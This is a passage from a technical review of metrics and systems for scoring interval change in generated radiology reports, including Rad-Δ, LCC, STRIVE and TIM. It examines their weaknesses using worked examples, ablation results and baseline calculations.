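| Brain MRI, written errors against paraphrases | 0.56 / 0.66 | 0.24 / 0.15 | 0.34 / 0.37 | 0.12 / 0.14 |

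Rad-Δ is the only one above chance in every row, though barely so for paraphrased brain MRI reports. It also scored 0.87 at separating generated reports that language models had judged correct from those judged incorrect. The comparison favors Rad-Δ somewhat, because Patel and Liu chose its settings using the same kinds of edits on other reports. The results for Change-F1 show that a method has to recognize a reworded finding as the same one, in addition to matching findings with their changes.

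Speed matters if the score is used as a reward, since training may require scoring many thousands of reports. Rad-Δ takes about 0.1 seconds per report, compared with 2.1 for Change-F1 and 6.2 for GREEN.

Only the change labels, not the final score, have been checked against radiologists. Patel and Liu compared these labels with reference labels for 979 pairs of chest X-rays. A program had extracted the reference labels from the radiologists' reports, and radiologists had then accepted or rejected each one. Agreement was high (kappa 0.89), but lower for pneumonia (0.65) than for pneumothorax (0.98).

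The reference labels had only three classes (improving, stable and worsening), so Patel and Liu had to count "resolved" as improving and "new" as worsening. Of the 232 findings with the reference label "improving", Rad-Δ labelled 215 "improved" and only one "resolved". The test is good evidence that Rad-Δ can identify the direction of a change, but it can't show whether Rad-Δ distinguishes a smaller effusion from one that has resolved.

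### Four descriptions of the same effusion

The published rules also allow a test on the earlier reference sentence, "The right pleural effusion has resolved." Candidates A and B are the same as before, and C and D are new. The table assumes the software labels every sentence correctly.

| Candidate | Right about the right side today? | Temporal F1 | Coarse LCC | Fine LCC | Rad-Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
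| A: "The right pleural effusion has increased." | No | 0 | Wrong | Wrong | About 0 |
| B: "No pleural effusion." | Yes | 0 | Omitted | Omitted | About 0 |
| C: "The right pleural effusion has decreased." | No | 0 | Correct | Wrong | About 0 |
| D: "The left pleural effusion has resolved." | Not stated | 1 | Correct | Correct | About 1 |

Only candidate B correctly describes the right side today, yet it gets no credit from any of these scores. That is defensible for a measure of change, because B leaves the change out. But temporal F1 and Rad-Δ don't distinguish this omission from A's dangerous error. LCC separates the two only slightly, by counting both as misses and A also as a false alarm for its wrong label. Coarse LCC scores C higher than both, even though C implies that fluid remains.

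D gets full marks even though it is about the wrong lung. LCC's language model records the side, but the matching program doesn't require the sides to match. Rad-Δ gives body parts half the weight when it pairs findings, and the shared words "effusion" and "resolved" are enough to make a pair.

Rad-Δ can also give a near-perfect score to a false denial. If the reference is "The pleural effusion has not resolved", the label is "stable". The candidate "No pleural effusion" contains no statement of change, which the metric counts as agreeing with "stable". The pair therefore scores about 1, even though the two sentences contradict each other about whether today's scan shows an effusion.

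A generator could score well on change while being wrong about the current state, so these scores need a separate measure of whether each finding is present. CheXbert F1 could be that measure, provided that CheXbert correctly labels findings described as "resolved".

### Separating presence from change

*STRIVE* divides report writing in a similar way. Most longitudinal generators decide what is present, what has changed and how to word it within a single model. STRIVE gives these decisions to separate models, which its developers call agents:

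1. The diagnosis agent marks each of CheXpert's 14 categories as present, uncertain or absent, on both the earlier and the current X-ray. It combines the outputs of seven existing models. Three give probabilities, and four write reports that CheXbert turns into labels.
2. The attribute agent describes the severity and location of each disease found on the current scan.
3. The change agent labels each of 12 diseases new, increased, stable, decreased, resolved or "none", which means no statement of change.
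4. A fixed set of rules, the consistency gate, corrects some conflicts between presence and change.
5. A language model writes the report from these decisions. It also receives a draft from another generator and three similar reports as models of style.
6. A validation agent checks the text against the decisions. It adds missing findings and inserts missing change words, turning "atelectasis" into "new atelectasis", for example.

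The change agent receives the earlier report, the number of days between the scans, and the presence labels and probabilities for both dates, but not the X-rays. This makes its reasoning easier to inspect, but a probability is a poor measure of a finding's size. If a classifier already assigns a small effusion a probability of 98%, that number can hardly rise when the effusion doubles in size.

The change agent first learned from labels taken from reports. The developers added a copy of each training pair with the earlier and current evidence swapped, so "new" became "resolved" and "increased" became "decreased". These copies should discourage the agent from assuming that patients follow a typical course.

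### A reward for the right direction

The developers then trained the change agent with reinforcement learning. The agent wrote six answers to each case, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The reward is an average of three F1 scores:

reward = (F1 for detection + F1 for direction + F1 for exact label) / 3

Detection requires only that both the agent and the reference give the finding one of the five change labels. Direction uses the same grouping as coarse LCC. For a single finding whose correct label is "resolved", the formula gives these rewards:

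| Agent's answer | Detection | Direction | Exact label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Decreased | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Stable | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Increased | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The developers wanted a reversal to score lowest, and they criticize other methods for treating it as no worse than a missed change. But in this example, "increased" earns as much as "stable" and more than no label. To meet that aim, the reward would need a penalty for stating the wrong direction.

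The partial credit for "decreased" is reasonable if only the direction of change matters, but generous if the aim is to describe today's scan, because "decreased" implies that some fluid is left and "resolved" means that none is.

The reward had little effect on direction. Removing the reinforcement learning stage lowered coarse LCC from 0.394 to 0.389 and fine LCC from 0.283 to 0.259. Both lower scores fall within the full system's 95% confidence intervals, and the developers did not publish a direct test of the difference. The reward may have helped the agent choose between labels such as "decreased" and "resolved", but the evidence is weak.

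### What the gate permits

The consistency gate always keeps the diagnosis agent's output when the two agents conflict. If the diagnosis agent marks a finding as present and the change agent labels it resolved, the gate changes "resolved" to "decreased". This prevents the report from describing an effusion as both present and gone. But if the finding has in fact resolved and the diagnosis agent is wrong, the gate replaces a correct label with an incorrect one.

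CheXbert could also cause this error. If one of the four report writers correctly produces "the effusion has resolved" but CheXbert marks the effusion as present, the diagnosis agent receives that label as evidence. If the agent then concludes that the effusion is present, the gate will forbid the word "resolved". The other six models make this less likely, and nobody has measured how often it happens.

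The gate is less strict about findings judged absent. If the change agent labels such a finding new or increased, and the earlier report mentions it as present, the gate changes the label to "decreased". By the usual definitions the label should be "resolved", since a decreased finding is still present. Coarse LCC can't detect this mistake because it merges the two labels.

Removing the gate lowered LCC only slightly (coarse from 0.394 to 0.389, fine from 0.283 to 0.274) and left CheXbert F1 unchanged. A gate that allowed "resolved" for every finding that was present before and is now absent would be easy to test.

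### What happened without the change agent

Removing the change agent had a much larger effect, but mainly on LCC:

| Measure | Full system | Without change agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse LCC | 0.394 | 0.148 |
| Fine LCC | 0.283 | 0.095 |
| CheXbert F1 | 0.620 | 0.622 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.270 | 0.260 |
| GREEN | 0.342 | 0.337 |
| 1/RadCliQ (higher is better) | 1.173 | 1.132 |

Coarse LCC fell by 62%, RadGraph F1 by 4% and GREEN by less than 2%. Judged by the general metrics alone, the change agent would seem nearly useless. GREEN's small drop is the most surprising, because omitting a comparison is one of its error categories and the share of the reference's changes that the reports left out rose from 46% to 83%.

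That rise also shows that the fall in LCC is only partly due to getting changes wrong. Without the change agent, the system mostly stopped mentioning change. The validation agent affects LCC in a similar way. Coarse LCC rose from 0.338 to 0.394 after the agent edited the reports, and much of its work consists of inserting single words.

### How good is an LCC of 0.394?

STRIVE's score is more than twice that of the best competing system, but a simple calculation gives a more demanding comparison. The reference reports contain 3,275 statements of change, of which 2,219 are "stable". Imagine a program that ignores the X-rays and writes that every finding is unchanged, often enough to match every statement. Its F1 would be zero for every label except "stable":

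F1 for stable = 2 × 2,219 / (2,219 + 3,275) = 0.808

coarse LCC = 0.808 / 3 = 0.269

fine LCC = 0.808 / 5 = 0.162

This program would beat all ten competing systems on both versions. STRIVE still beats the program, so STRIVE does detect some real changes, but its lead on coarse LCC shrinks from 0.201 to 0.125.

The competing systems score so low because they leave out 71% to 87% of the changes in the references. MedRAX received only one image, yet it has the highest coarse LCC among them, at 0.193, compared with 0.187 for the best longitudinal generator. The confidence intervals overlap, so MedRAX may not be better, but a system that can't compare scans should not score as well as systems that can. It presumably matched some references by guessing, as other generators do when they invent comparisons.

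LCC does little to discourage such guesses because it ignores changes that appear only in the generated report. The reference states no change in 668 of the 2,058 test cases, so a generator could invent a comparison in every one of them without lowering its LCC score. Patel and Liu's metric discourages guessing more, since an invented worsening or improvement scores 0 and lowers the report's average.

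The references contain only 87 "resolved" statements. Nine of the ten competing systems matched none of them, and the tenth, LLM-RG4, had an F1 of 0.023, which is what one correct answer would give. STRIVE reached 0.193, a clear improvement but still its lowest F1 for any label.

### Training on change without a reward

Patel and Liu took a simpler approach than reinforcement learning. They began every training report with a line listing the kinds of change in the report, such as "WORSENED. IMPROVED. No other interval change." The generator therefore has to state the kinds of change before it describes anything else. They removed this line before scoring.

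On brain MRI, with the same data and model, the new format raised the share of worsening findings that the generator reported from 25% to 46%. The generator's agreement with the radiologists about which kinds of change had occurred rose only from 0.182 to 0.197. Adding an earlier training stage, in which the model predicted the kinds of change from the two scans alone, raised agreement to 0.236.

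The gain was less certain on chest X-rays. The released version of MAIRA-2 scored 0.188 on the same measure. Ordinary further training raised this to 0.215, and training with the status line raised it to 0.230. The difference between the last two scores could easily be due to chance.

Rad-Δ supplied the labels for this training and also scored the results, so a systematic mistake in its labels could inflate the scores. Patel and Liu checked the brain MRI results with a separate language model, which ranked nine systems in almost the same order as Rad-Δ. Language models that graded the reports also rated Patel and Liu's higher when something had changed, but radiologists have not yet graded them.

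Patel and Liu also split their results by whether the reference contained a change, which guards against the bias toward "stable". One version of MedGemma hardly ever reported a change, so it scored 0.988 out of 1 on patients with no change, but its overall agreement about kinds of change was 0.024.

### Deriving change from presence labels

*TIM* scores change without relying on any change words. It treats the two X-rays as the first and last frames of a short video, with two learned frames between them, and generates a report for each date. To test whether the two reports are consistent, it runs CheXbert on both generated reports and both real ones, then classifies each disease as stable, worsening or improving according to how its label changed between the dates.

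An effusion that is present in the earlier report and absent in the current one counts as improved. But if the current report reads "the effusion has resolved" and CheXbert still labels the effusion as present, it counts as stable. As with label F1, the score does not reflect this error if CheXbert mislabels the generated and real reports in the same way.

Presence labels also can't show a change in size. An effusion that grows from small to large is present on both dates, so it counts as stable. This test mostly detects diseases that appear or disappear, and misses the larger number that get better or worse.

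TIM's F1 was 0.91 for stable, 0.35 for worsening and 0.65 for improving. The paper reports an average of 0.84, but the unweighted average of the three scores is 0.64. The reported average must therefore give more weight to common classes, which hides how poorly the system recognizes worsening.

Rad-Δ, LCC and TIM's test all treat the radiologist's report as the truth, so they penalize a system when its report matches the images better than the radiologist's does. Radiologists' disagreements about small changes also affect the scores. LCC's coarse version does not penalize disagreement about whether a finding is new or larger, but it counts "stable" against "decreased" as an error. Giving partial credit for that pair, but none for opposite directions of change, would fit the way radiologists disagree.

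### Detecting wrong statements without a reference

A hospital that uses a report generator has no reference report to compare with, so it needs a way to find errors without one. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognize negation, left-right, transcription and interval-change errors. GPT-4 supplied most of the training material by writing artificial reports and inserting errors into them and into 307 real ones.

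Their best model, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.750 for errors of interval change. This was its lowest score among the four error types, though the others were only slightly higher, at 0.769 to 0.828. The whole dataset contained 153 reports with interval-change errors, so the test set had only about 30. The published confidence interval, 0.736 to 0.763, looks far too narrow for so few reports.

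Sun and colleagues then ran this model and GPT-4 on 55,339 real chest X-ray reports. The two models agreed on an error in 606 of them (1.1%). Two radiologists reviewed 200 of these, 50 for each kind of error. Both confirmed the error in 99 reports (50%), and at least one did in 163 (82%). That accuracy may be good enough for a tool that asks a radiologist to look again. The review doesn't show how many errors the models missed, because nobody checked a sample of the unflagged reports.

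The errors in the training prompt are contradictions between the findings and the impression. One example has decreased lung volumes in the findings but increased lung volumes in the impression. Another pairs consolidation in one lung with "Bilateral pneumonia", a contradiction that isn't really about change. A model trained this way learns to detect contradictions between two parts of a report.

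Such a check could still be useful for edited reports. For example, it could have caught GILBERT's reversal of the resolved pulmonary edema, because the findings section of that report contradicted the edited impression. But if a generator writes in both sections that an effusion has resolved when the fluid is still there, the report is consistent, and only a comparison with the images could expose the error.
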